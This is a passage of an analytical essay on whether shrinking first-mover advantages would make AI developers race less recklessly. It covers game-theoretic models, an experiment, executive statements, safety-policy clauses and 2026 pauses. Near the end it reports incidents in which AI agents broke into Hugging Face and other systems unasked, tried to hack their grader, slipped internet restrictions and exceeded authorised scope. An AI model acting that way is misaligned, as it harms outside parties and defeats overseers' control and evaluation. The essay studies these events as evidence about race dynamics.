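An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50 to 80 percent, and being first is worth 10. AGI built at the accelerated pace harms each country by 12, whichever builds it. If its rival keeps to the normal pace, a country that accelerates gains 0.3 × 10 = 3 from better odds but adds 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 of expected harm to itself, so it is better off not accelerating. If its rival has already accelerated, most of that harm is already expected. Accelerating too still gains 3 and adds only 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 of expected harm, so the country does it. Both are then worse off than if they had kept to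 the normal pace. If the first-mover advantage fell below 8, neither would accelerate in response to the other.

Companies can get stuck in the same way, as they do in the middle range of Choi and colleagues' model. A smaller advantage makes this less likely. But if the advantage is still large enough to sustain both outcomes, which one occurs depends on whether each side trusts the other to hold back.

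### What the models agree on and what they leave out

In all these models, reducing the first-mover advantage makes competitors more careful or has no effect. This supports the 2019 inference less than it appears to, because the models all assume its first premise, that competitors give up safety when they gain more from speed. The models' agreement shows that the rest of the argument is logically sound, but it is not evidence that real developers behave this way.

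The models differ on how small the advantage has to be before safety improves. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, every reduction helps until the leader is completely safe. In the example based on Han and colleagues, the prize can lose 99 percent of its value without changing safety choices. Nobody has measured the quantities needed to tell which is closer to the truth. If OpenAI and Google were the only two companies, the user numbers they reported in early 2026 would put k at 55 percent or more, and 55 percent is too low for a race in the first of the examples with k. But a company that arrived second without Google's search engine and phones might have had a much smaller share.

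The models also mostly leave out late-mover advantages. Choi and colleagues include what a follower learns from a rival's safety record, and Gan considers what happens when developers publish everything, but otherwise a late mover can't save money by learning from the leader's research. Lowering e or k could represent cheap imitation. That would capture the smaller reward for arriving first, but not that a faster leader would also speed up its followers.

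The models also assume that safety work only uses up resources or causes delay, or else they hold it fixed, so they leave out cases in which its benefits to the developer outweigh the resources and time it takes. Each model covers a single race, whereas frontier AI developers may race indefinitely.

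## Why small advantages and short leads can still sustain a race

A developer can have good reasons to hurry for a small reward, although Askell and colleagues inferred that if being first is worth little, so is speed. The developer may expect a rival to move first if it waits, or it may be so close to several rivals that a few weeks decide who leads. The people running it may also hate falling behind.

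### How a small advantage brings a release forward

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole published the standard model of preemption in 1985. In it, two companies can each adopt a new technology that gets cheaper the longer they wait, and whoever adopts first earns more until the other follows. As in Hoppe's later model, each company plans to adopt slightly before the other, which moves the first adoption earlier until going first is no more profitable than following. Even a small advantage can start this race, because adopting a day earlier adds almost nothing to the cost and makes a company first.

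Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, applies this to AI in a preprint that is marked as preliminary and that no one has peer-reviewed. In his simplest example, a system's quality after t years of development is 1 − e^(−t), so it improves quickly at first and then slowly. A system keeps the quality it had on its release date. If money loses value at a rate of 0.25 a year, a company with no rival picks the date that maximises

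e^(−0.25t) · (1 − e^(−t))

which is 1.61 years. The expression is then worth 0.535.

Now add a rival. The first company to release gets a share α of the market for good, and the other gets 1 − α. The follower has nobody left to beat, so it takes the full 1.61 years. The first release comes at the date t when leading and following pay the same:

α · e^(−0.25t) · (1 − e^(−t)) = (1 − α) · 0.535

Qi also assumes that the harm a system does to society is the square of the quality it still lacks. His formulas give these results:

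| First mover's share | First release | Quality of that system | Harm it does | Value to each company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.61 years | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 51% | 1.16 years | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 55% | 0.75 years | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 60% | 0.52 years | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

One extra percentage point of the market brings the first release forward by more than five months and more than doubles the harm. The effect is large because a developer loses very little by releasing slightly before the best date. For small advantages, the release moves forward by about 5√(α − ½) years, where α is the first mover's market share. Because of the square root, an advantage one hundredth the size still moves the release forward by a tenth as much. A share of 50.1 percent would bring it forward by about eight weeks.

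The last column also matters for measuring first-mover advantages. The two companies end up with equal profits because the first mover gives up its whole advantage by releasing early. Someone who compared their profits afterwards would find no benefit from being first and might conclude that the companies had no reason to race. So when studies of other industries find that pioneers earn no more than followers, one possible reason is that the pioneers competed hard to be early.

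The example depends on a first-mover advantage that no frontier developer could expect from a single model, though. With α at 60 percent, the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market forever, even though its system has a quality of 0.41 and the follower later launches one with a quality of 0.80.

Qi thinks real releases fit his theory, citing November 2025, when OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic all released models within two weeks. But four companies with similar chips and methods might well finish at about the same time without trying to preempt anyone. His formula doesn't clearly predict the cluster either. He says both companies release on the early date, but in the formula the follower waits.

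### When both companies can afford to wait

Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if a company gains little enough by adopting a new technology before its rival, both can adopt it late and at the same time. Each waits because it knows that adopting early would only make the other adopt early too.

Suppose two developers each plan another three months of tests. A developer that skips them expects to lose $200 million through failures and unhappy customers, but to earn an extra $50 million for every week it has the market to itself. If its rival can release its own untested system within two weeks, skipping the tests earns only $100 million, less than it costs, so both keep testing. If the rival needs six weeks, skipping them earns $300 million, and each developer has an incentive to release first.

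A short lead therefore makes restraint easier in this example, because the rival's quick response takes away the reward. But this holds only if the first mover's advantage ends when the rival arrives. If the customers it wins in those two weeks stay for years and are worth $1 billion, the developer does better by skipping the tests, however quickly its rival can respond. Qi's first mover keeps its share permanently, which is why a 51 percent share is enough to start a rush.

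Preemption is therefore probably a greater danger with a new kind of product than with the next version of an existing one. ChatGPT kept most of its lead among consumers after rivals caught up, whereas having the best model for a few weeks brings a much smaller lasting advantage. Even when the advantage is temporary, developers may not wait. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, both an early rush and late joint adoption are possible, and a developer that expects its rival to rush should rush too.

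### Competition between level rivals

When late movers can catch up easily, developers spend more time level with one another, and level rivals may compete hardest. In the 1985 model by Harris and Vickers, a player that falls far enough behind gives up, and the leader can then proceed as if it were alone. In their 1987 model, where progress depends partly on luck, both players try harder as the gap between them closes. In laboratory work by Breitmoser and colleagues, subjects also invested most when they were close.

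Philippe Aghion and colleagues explained in 2005 why tougher competition can give companies more reason to innovate. Suppose two equally advanced companies each earn $1 billion a year, and a company that gets ahead earns $3 billion. Getting ahead is worth an extra $2 billion a year. If a price war cuts the equally advanced companies' earnings to $0.2 billion each, getting ahead is worth an extra $2.8 billion, so they have more reason to innovate even though they earn less. The price war gives a company that is far behind less reason to innovate, because the most it can hope for in the near future is to catch up and join it. Aghion and colleagues found signs of both effects in British patent data, where innovation first rose with competition and then fell.

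How long a lead lasts also matters. If a lead is worth $2.8 billion a year, a seven-week lead is worth about $380 million and a one-week lead about $54 million. In a 2001 model, Aghion, Harris, Howitt and Vickers found that a little imitation almost always speeds up innovation, because it keeps companies level, while a lot of imitation slows it down, because leads end too soon to recover what they cost to gain. The objection to the 2019 argument therefore holds when catching up is fairly easy and fails when it is very easy. Nobody has worked out which case describes frontier AI. These studies also concern spending on innovation, and a developer could spend more on research without cutting its safety tests.

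*The IAEA Solution* models a deal in which a laggard promises not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal needs no outside authority to enforce it. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, whether the rivals can avoid a race depends on the size of the gap between them.

### What a pause costs when catching up is easy

When catching up is easy, a developer also loses less by pausing. Suppose the leader is seven weeks ahead, about the median lead among top models, and stops work on its next model while its rival continues. Suppose also that whichever company is behind halves the gap every four months.

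| Length of pause | Leader's position when it resumes | Position four months later | Delay before anyone reaches the next capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 3 weeks ahead | 1.5 weeks ahead | 4 weeks |
| 7 weeks | Level | Level | 7 weeks |
| 12 weeks | 5 weeks behind | 2.5 weeks behind | 7 weeks |
| 26 weeks | 19 weeks behind | 9.5 weeks behind | 7 weeks |

A developer that pauses for 12 weeks loses first place but soon nearly catches up with its rival. If catching up were hard, it would stay five weeks behind or fall further back. The developer may also be able to afford the lost sales. If having the best model is worth $875 million over seven weeks, as in the earlier example, a four-week pause costs $500 million, which is less than 1 percent of a year's sales. Holding back a finished model for tests should cost less than stopping research, because the researchers can keep working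 on the next model during the tests.

The last column of the table shows that the rival reaches the next capability after seven weeks, however long the leader pauses. When catching up is easy, a lone pause does the developer little harm, but it also does little to delay the danger. It can still be worthwhile if the developer uses the time to make its own system safer, or if its rival pauses too.

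A pause may also hurt a developer more than these figures suggest. Investors and researchers might move to the new leader. The developer can catch up quickly only while its rivals keep publishing their ideas or selling their best models. If being first brings a lasting reward, as it may with a new kind of product, a short lead makes pausing riskier, because a pause of even a few weeks can lose the developer first place.

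### More rivals

If late movers can enter cheaply, more companies are likely to join the race. The effect on safety is less obvious than it sounds. In the simplest economic model of a contest, each company's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. If winning is worth V more than losing, each of N identical companies should spend

V · (N − 1) / N²

With V at $10 billion, each company spends $2.5 billion if two are racing and $1.6 billion if five are. Each company spends less in the larger race because its own spending does less to improve its chances, but total spending rises from $5 billion to $8 billion.

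*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds a choice between speed and safety. In its model, companies divide limited resources between reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner and making it less likely to cause a catastrophe. Dividing the same total resources among more companies shifts some of those resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the economists work, the model assumes that companies see enormous value in being first. The result therefore doesn't show that many companies would race for a small reward.

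They also find that above a critical market size, developers race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Suppose there are five equally capable developers. Whoever builds AGI, there is a 60 percent chance of a disaster in which every developer loses 20, and if there is no disaster, the winner gains 10. The winner can expect 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8, and everyone else can expect −12. A developer that drops out can therefore expect −12, while one that stays in has a one-in-five chance of winning and can expect −11.2. So it stays in, although all five would be better off if nobody built AGI.

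*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race based on the same idea. A disaster harms everyone, whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when a company compares leading with following. If it cancels completely, even a tiny reward for being first makes leading the better choice. In the paper's example with five developers, staying in the race would still be worth 0.08 more than leaving if the prize were 1 instead of 10.

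But the expected harm from disaster cancels out only if the developer's own decision doesn't affect the danger. If joining the race raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 61 percent, the added risk lowers the developer's expected payoff by 0.2. Joining is still worthwhile for a prize of 10, but not for a prize of 1. Joining also costs money, and a gain of 0.08 would not justify building a data centre. So the size of the reward still matters, except to a developer that thinks its own conduct doesn't affect the danger.

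Economists disagree about whether more rivals make a race more dangerous. In Polborn's (2025) model, having a second competitor creates the danger, but further competitors make everyone less reckless. Qi finds the opposite, that more companies lead to earlier releases, largely because he fixes the first mover's share of the market and splits the rest equally among the followers. If the first mover gets 55 percent, a single follower gets 45 percent, but each of four followers gets only about 11 percent, so adding companies makes it much worse to be late. In his formula, the release date depends only on the ratio between the first mover's share and each follower's, so adding companies doesn't change the date if that ratio stays the same.

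More rivals also make restraint harder to arrange, because more companies have to take part. But in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company that can convincingly commit to going slowly leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few companies it can also make AGI safer, because each then has more to spend on safety.

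### When two rivals can hold back

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking companies would voluntarily slow down. Each company can change its speed at any moment, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety research advances at a constant fraction g of full speed. Whenever the more capable company is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits.

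Fudenberg and Koh compare racing at full speed forever with pacing, in which the companies stay level with safety research. Let m be the rate at which profits grow when both companies advance together at full speed. If the risk of disaster is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, both companies earn more by pacing once that risk exceeds

(1 − g) · m

Suppose profits would grow by 20 percent a year at full speed, and safety research moves half as fast as capabilities can. Both companies then do better by pacing if the risk of disaster is above 10 percent a year. If safety research moves at 80 percent of full speed, the threshold falls to 4 percent, because the companies give up less growth by waiting for it.

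This is a direct problem for the 2019 inference. The companies in this comparison are always level with each other, and m measures what they gain by advancing together. If the risk is 5 percent a year and the threshold is 10 percent, both prefer full speed even though neither expects to get ahead. Better AI is worth more to customers, so companies gain from speed even without a first-mover advantage.

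Above the threshold, pacing is possible but not certain. Racing and pacing can both be equilibria at intermediate levels of risk, and racing stops being an equilibrium only at high levels. When one company is ahead in a pacing equilibrium, it advances a chosen distance beyond safety research and then stops until either safety research or its rival catches up. The follower runs at full speed while it is behind, so the leader's pause doesn't require the follower to slow down, as long as the follower stops when it draws level.

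The companies are more likely to pace themselves if safety research is faster, the danger is greater, or they care more about the future. This analysis covers only two companies, and adding a third could make pacing more fragile.

### Knowing where rivals stand

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race can become more dangerous when competitors know one another's capabilities. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that this knowledge makes a race safer overall, unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small edge in performance almost guarantees victory. Rivals may learn that they are close and drastically reduce safety, but they may also learn that they are far apart and compete less.

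The two results fit together because the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model is as decisive as possible, with the slightest edge always winning. Competition for chatbot customers is much less decisive, since a slightly better model wins only some of them. In that competition, knowing where their rivals stand should make developers somewhat more careful. The same knowledge might make them reckless if a small lead in AI that does its own research could decide the whole race.

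When companies stop racing also depends on whether they can observe each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that advance until they stop for good. At first, each company continues whatever its rival does because the gain exceeds the danger, as when another month of progress raises its profits by 3 percent and brings a 2 percent chance of losing everything. Once the danger exceeds the gain, each company wants to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by that point, because each knows that the other will follow.

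If a company is slow to detect that its rival has stopped, the race can go on forever, and disaster is then certain. Quicker detection prevents this, but then each company would like to wait until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

Distrust can also sustain a race. If two companies suspect strongly enough that the other will never stop, neither stops. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can at first make companies less likely to stop, because those that could have stopped on trust now wait for proof. Further improvements then make stopping more likely. In all these cases, companies keep racing because they can't be sure that their rivals will stop, even without a larger first-mover advantage.

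### Do people respond to the prize or to their rivals?

These models assume that competitors calculate what is best for them. Real people may care more about falling behind than about what they would win. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a test of how people behave in a simple online race. The researchers recruited 471 people and included 338 in their main analysis.

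The participants played in pairs, each in the role of a technology company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned between 0.6 and 2.4 points each round, always more for Unsafe than for Safe.

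A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to how often the winner had played Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a winner who had played it in every round.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
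| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, but the results did not support them. People did not take less risk when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict how they played. The group with a 10 percent maximum took more risks, but the researchers added that group later.

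The clearest of the other patterns was that people tended to play Unsafe after their rival had done so. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after an Unsafe move by the rival as after a Safe one, so someone who would play Unsafe half the time after a Safe move would do so about 70 percent of the time after an Unsafe one. But part of this may be because some pairs are more reckless than others from the start. In the analysis planned in advance, which allows for such differences, the odds rise by only about a third, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance.

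The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker still. In one detailed analysis, people who were behind played Unsafe more often, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048) and applies to rounds after both players had chosen Safe. After a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, that players who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. A similar analysis that excluded first choices found no significant effect of being behind.

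The experiment also can't show that people care more about falling behind than about the prize, because the prize was always 100 points, far more than anyone was likely to earn from the rounds themselves. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, you each get 59 points if you do the same. If you play Unsafe just once, you win by half a step and can expect about 99 points, even with a maximum risk of 90 percent. Testing the 2019 inference would require running the same race with different prizes for first place.

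Other contest experiments come closer to that test. Fernández Domingos and Han cite several as showing that people often take greater risks when more of the reward goes to the winner. In a 2011 laboratory experiment by Christine Harbring and Bernd Irlenbusch, a wider gap between the winner's and loser's pay led people both to work harder and to sabotage one another more. People do respond to the size of the prize, so shrinking the reward for being first should help. But the participants were competing for small sums, and none of them was running a company that might not survive if it fell behind.

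If developers do copy their rivals, a smaller reward may not end a race that has already begun, because each developer will still see the others taking risks. But copying can also spread caution. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated players who learn from one another's success. When the maximum risk was 90 percent and the players reliably copied whatever worked best, the most successful strategy was to start with Safe and then repeat the rival's last move, which means that two players who both follow it never take a risk.

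## What developers said and did about being first

In investor pitches, memos and interviews, several developers have said what they believe about being first, and enough time has now passed to check some of those beliefs.

### What they expected

In spring 2023 Anthropic was trying to raise $5 billion over two years. According to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023), it told investors that it would spend a billion dollars on a model ten times as powerful as existing ones. TechCrunch obtained the investor documents and reported that Anthropic also predicted in them that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later.

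The forecast looks wrong so far. The developer with the best model has changed often since early 2024, and Anthropic itself started late and caught up. But the forecast is mostly about the years after 2026, so it could still come true if AI speeds up AI research enough. It may also have meant only that newcomers could not catch the leaders. In September 2026, Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that other developers would find it hard to catch OpenAI and Anthropic. Two months later, Google said its new Gemini 4 Neon ranked first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

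A pitch is also weak evidence of what Anthropic believed, because a company asking investors for billions of dollars has a reason to tell them that nobody will be able to catch up with the leading companies.

That same month, Google engineer Luke Sernau predicted nearly the opposite in an internal memo. He circulated it in early April, according to Fortune (2023), and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it in May, after it leaked, in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had lasting protection against competitors. He pointed out that outsiders had built chatbots on Meta's LLaMA model for a few hundred dollars each within weeks of its leak, and that Google's researchers kept taking its secrets to other companies.

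Sernau was right that technical leads would be short. He also thought people would not pay for a restricted model if a free, unrestricted one was about as good. That has been wrong so far, since OpenAI and Anthropic now earn tens of billions of dollars a year from restricted models, though he could reply that the free ones still aren't quite as good. The memo was one employee's opinion, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he disagreed with its conclusions.

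If Sernau had been right about customers, the 2019 inference would have been weaker. When free models are always close behind, a developer gains little by being first and may lose customers with every restriction it adds. A weak first-mover advantage could then lead to fewer safeguards.

The New York Times reported in April 2023 that Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, had told colleagues it would be a fatal error to worry about things they could fix later. He argued that whoever starts first wins in the long run, and that the head start can be a matter of weeks.

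Microsoft's chatbot for Bing came out six weeks before Google's Bard, but the head start doesn't seem to have helped it much. In October 2025 Microsoft reported about 150 million monthly users for its AI assistants, less than a quarter of the number Google reported for Gemini. ChatGPT, which came out before either of them, had more users than both, so Schillace may have been right about the first mover.

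Eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would keep making better models but would "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). He was right, but OpenAI did not slow down. Earlier that week, Altman had written on X that OpenAI would bring some releases forward, and by April the Financial Times was reporting that OpenAI's testers had days instead of the months they once had. This shows that a developer can expect late movers to catch up and still speed up. It doesn't refute the 2019 inference, because a lead can shrink without the reward for being first shrinking too.

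In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the bigger risk (Lazarus, 2025, *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*). His example was a company that builds its data centres on the assumption that superintelligence is five years away when it is possible in three.

Suppose building early wastes $200 billion if superintelligence comes late, and building late costs L if it comes early, which has a probability of p. Building early is then the better choice if

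p · L > (1 − p) · $200 billion

If a developer sees a 50 percent chance that the prize is close, hurrying is worthwhile only if being late would cost it more than $200 billion. At 20 percent, the loss would have to exceed $800 billion, which was about two-fifths of Meta's market value at the time. A developer that thinks being late would be catastrophic will therefore hurry even if it doubts that the prize is close.

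Nobody can check Zuckerberg's example until at least 2028, and it was about data centres, not safety tests. A year later, according to ETV Bharat, he said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, so a developer can fear being late and still hold a model back.

### Releases that answered a rival

Showing that a rival made a developer less careful requires evidence that the developer changed its release date because of the rival, and that the new date left less time for safety work. The amount of such evidence varies a lot among the known cases.

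After its "code red" over ChatGPT, Google announced its Bard chatbot on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented its Bing chatbot. In April, Bloomberg reported that employees who tested Bard had called it a pathological liar and asked Google not to launch it. Bloomberg also reported that a manager had overruled her own team's assessment that Bard was not ready. She replied that she had passed the risks on to senior colleagues, who approved a limited experimental launch.

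Judging by the timing, ChatGPT and Microsoft almost certainly influenced the date. How much this reduced safety is less clear, because the main known harm was embarrassment, and Google might have overruled the same team even if it had waited a year.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's executives had wanted to launch ahead of Google. The Washington Post reported that safety staff had to fit their tests into about a week, and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites the Post's story as evidence that developers rush their tests for dangerous capabilities. Both newspapers' stories rely heavily on unnamed sources.

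Altman publicly gave DeepSeek as his reason for promising to bring releases forward, but it is hard to say which releases OpenAI moved up. It launched its o3-mini model that Friday, though Altman had said two weeks earlier that the model would come out at about that time.

Developers have also released models before publishing the model cards that describe how they tested them and what risks they found. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before its model card, and xAI released Grok 4 that July, about six weeks before its model card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier.

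These cases are weaker evidence of racing than they may seem. A developer can finish its tests on time and still publish the document late, and Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. There is also no public evidence that a particular rival caused any of the delays. A developer with no competitors might also leave the paperwork until last, since no customer is waiting for it. The insurance article, however, cites a 2025 CNBC report of developers testing for dangerous capabilities only after release, which would be much more serious than publishing a document late.

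The same article suggests a reason to hurry that has little to do with coming first. AI startups lose a lot of money and depend on investors who expect rapid growth. If growth stalls, the investors may leave, and the company may have to close or sell itself to owners who will push harder. Its managers may therefore worry more about falling behind than about a rare disaster. The risk that falling to fifth could end the company would make them hurry even if first place were worth hardly more than second.

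### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The leading developers publish rules about the safeguards a dangerous model must have. Some of these rules let a developer use weaker safeguards if its rivals do.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI said the last condition was meant to avoid a race to the bottom on safety.

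Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10 and OpenAI normally requires an 8. If a rival releases a dangerous model with a score of 3, OpenAI could lower its requirement to 4. A second developer with the same clause could do the same, but neither could go below 3. The clause stops developers from undercutting the least careful company, but it lets them drop almost to that company's level. When catching up is cheap, more companies can build dangerous models, so at least one of them is more likely to be careless.

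The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but it is vague. Once one unprotected model is available, each developer can argue that a second would add little danger. If five developers release models on that basis, the combined danger could be large.

Anthropic had a similar clause in its Responsible Scaling Policy by October 2024. The company said it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. If it did so, it said, it would acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

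Anthropic had previously promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone while competitors continued.

If the typical lead is about seven weeks, Anthropic will rarely have a significant one, so its promise to pause will rarely apply. The easier it is for late movers to catch up, the less the promise is worth, which is the opposite of what the 2019 inference gave reason to hope.

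Kaplan's argument has some merit, because one developer pausing alone does little to delay a danger that rivals will create a few weeks later. But it leaves out the harm that the developer's own model could do in those weeks. The policy also sets only a minimum, and Anthropic has since held back more than the policy required.

### Holding back Mythos

In spring 2026 Anthropic did have a significant lead, at least in hacking. A draft announcement that leaked in March described its new model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic planned to release the model first to a small group of users, to learn about the risks and help defenders prepare. In late May, Fortune reported, only selected users had access to the model, by then called Mythos, and they were using it to find and fix flaws in their own software.

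According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict this, since a leader that is further ahead can be more careful.

Delaying Mythos didn't obviously hurt Anthropic. Its reported revenue grew about sevenfold between the end of 2025 and the end of July. But it was selling other Claude models throughout, and it might have earned even more with Mythos. Anthropic also had reasons to wait besides caution. According to the leaked draft, the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release, so a company that cared only about profit might have delayed it too.

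### The pauses after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills, though nobody had asked them to attack it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that they acted like a fanatically devoted collective that tried to hack the system grading its performance.

OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) on hold until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

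In September, OpenAI announced a longer pause. It said it would stop other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in its additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI did this because an agent had got around internet restrictions on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

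The table compares these pauses with the two at Anthropic that have fairly clear dates.

| What stopped | How long | Some rival releases meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| General release of Anthropic's Mythos | February to June | Meta's Muse Spark |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Meta's Muse Glimmer, xAI's Grok 4.6 |
| Training and tool use for OpenAI's best models | From late September, with no end date announced at the time | Google's Gemini 4 Argon |
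| Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved | Four Gemini 4 models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 |
| Initial training of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks from November | Google's Gemini 4 Neon |

Anthropic's models had also broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August the company said it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) for several weeks. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day.

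Rivals kept releasing models during every pause in the table, and OpenAI stopped anyway. There is no sign that customers or investors punished it. Axios reported OpenAI's fast-growing revenue on 29 September, the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Neither report rules out a loss, because both reflect months of earlier growth and customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra.

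The pauses are still weak evidence for the 2019 inference. Accidents prompted OpenAI's pauses, most likely because they showed OpenAI that its systems were more dangerous than it had thought. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a higher chance of a damaging failure can make a company wait even if the reward for being first stays the same. OpenAI also had to consider lawsuits, regulators and its reputation. With only two companies and a few pauses, we can't compare developers that expected a large reward for being first with similar ones that expected a small reward.

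### Calls to slow down together

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. His reasons for slowing down were the attack on Hugging Face and the growing use of AI to build better AI. He worried that a swarm like the one behind that attack could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He called for outside evaluators with the same access as employees, then common limits among developers in democratic countries, and finally an agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators.

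Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This implies he still thinks a developer that slowed down alone would lose some of that advantage. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The release broke no promise, since Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting training or progress, but it shows that the call changed little on its own.

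Altman agreed and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would reduce the danger of misuse but leave much of the race intact, because developers could still use unreleased models to speed up their own research. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

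In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says that the developers have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. A developer with a short lead has more reason to restrict what outsiders see, because a leaked method could erase most of that lead. These restrictions matter because companies that can't check whether their rivals have stopped may never stop themselves.

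Amodei also thinks caution can be good for business. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says many recruits joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in adopting the practice. If he is right, a developer that cuts back on safety loses some of the researchers it needs to move fast. But his evidence comes from his own recruiting, and thezvi points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them.

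Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Anthropic therefore has a safety argument for staying in front, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether it wants to lead for the sake of safety or out of ambition.

### Six weeks in November

The second essay, published on 30 November, announced a pause that was not prompted by an accident. Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. It used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

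Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the top American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay is almost as long as the median lead. In November the research group METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, so a six-week delay may now give up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have before. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to move more than 100 others, including leaders of its capabilities research (Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). These moves could slow the company even after training starts.

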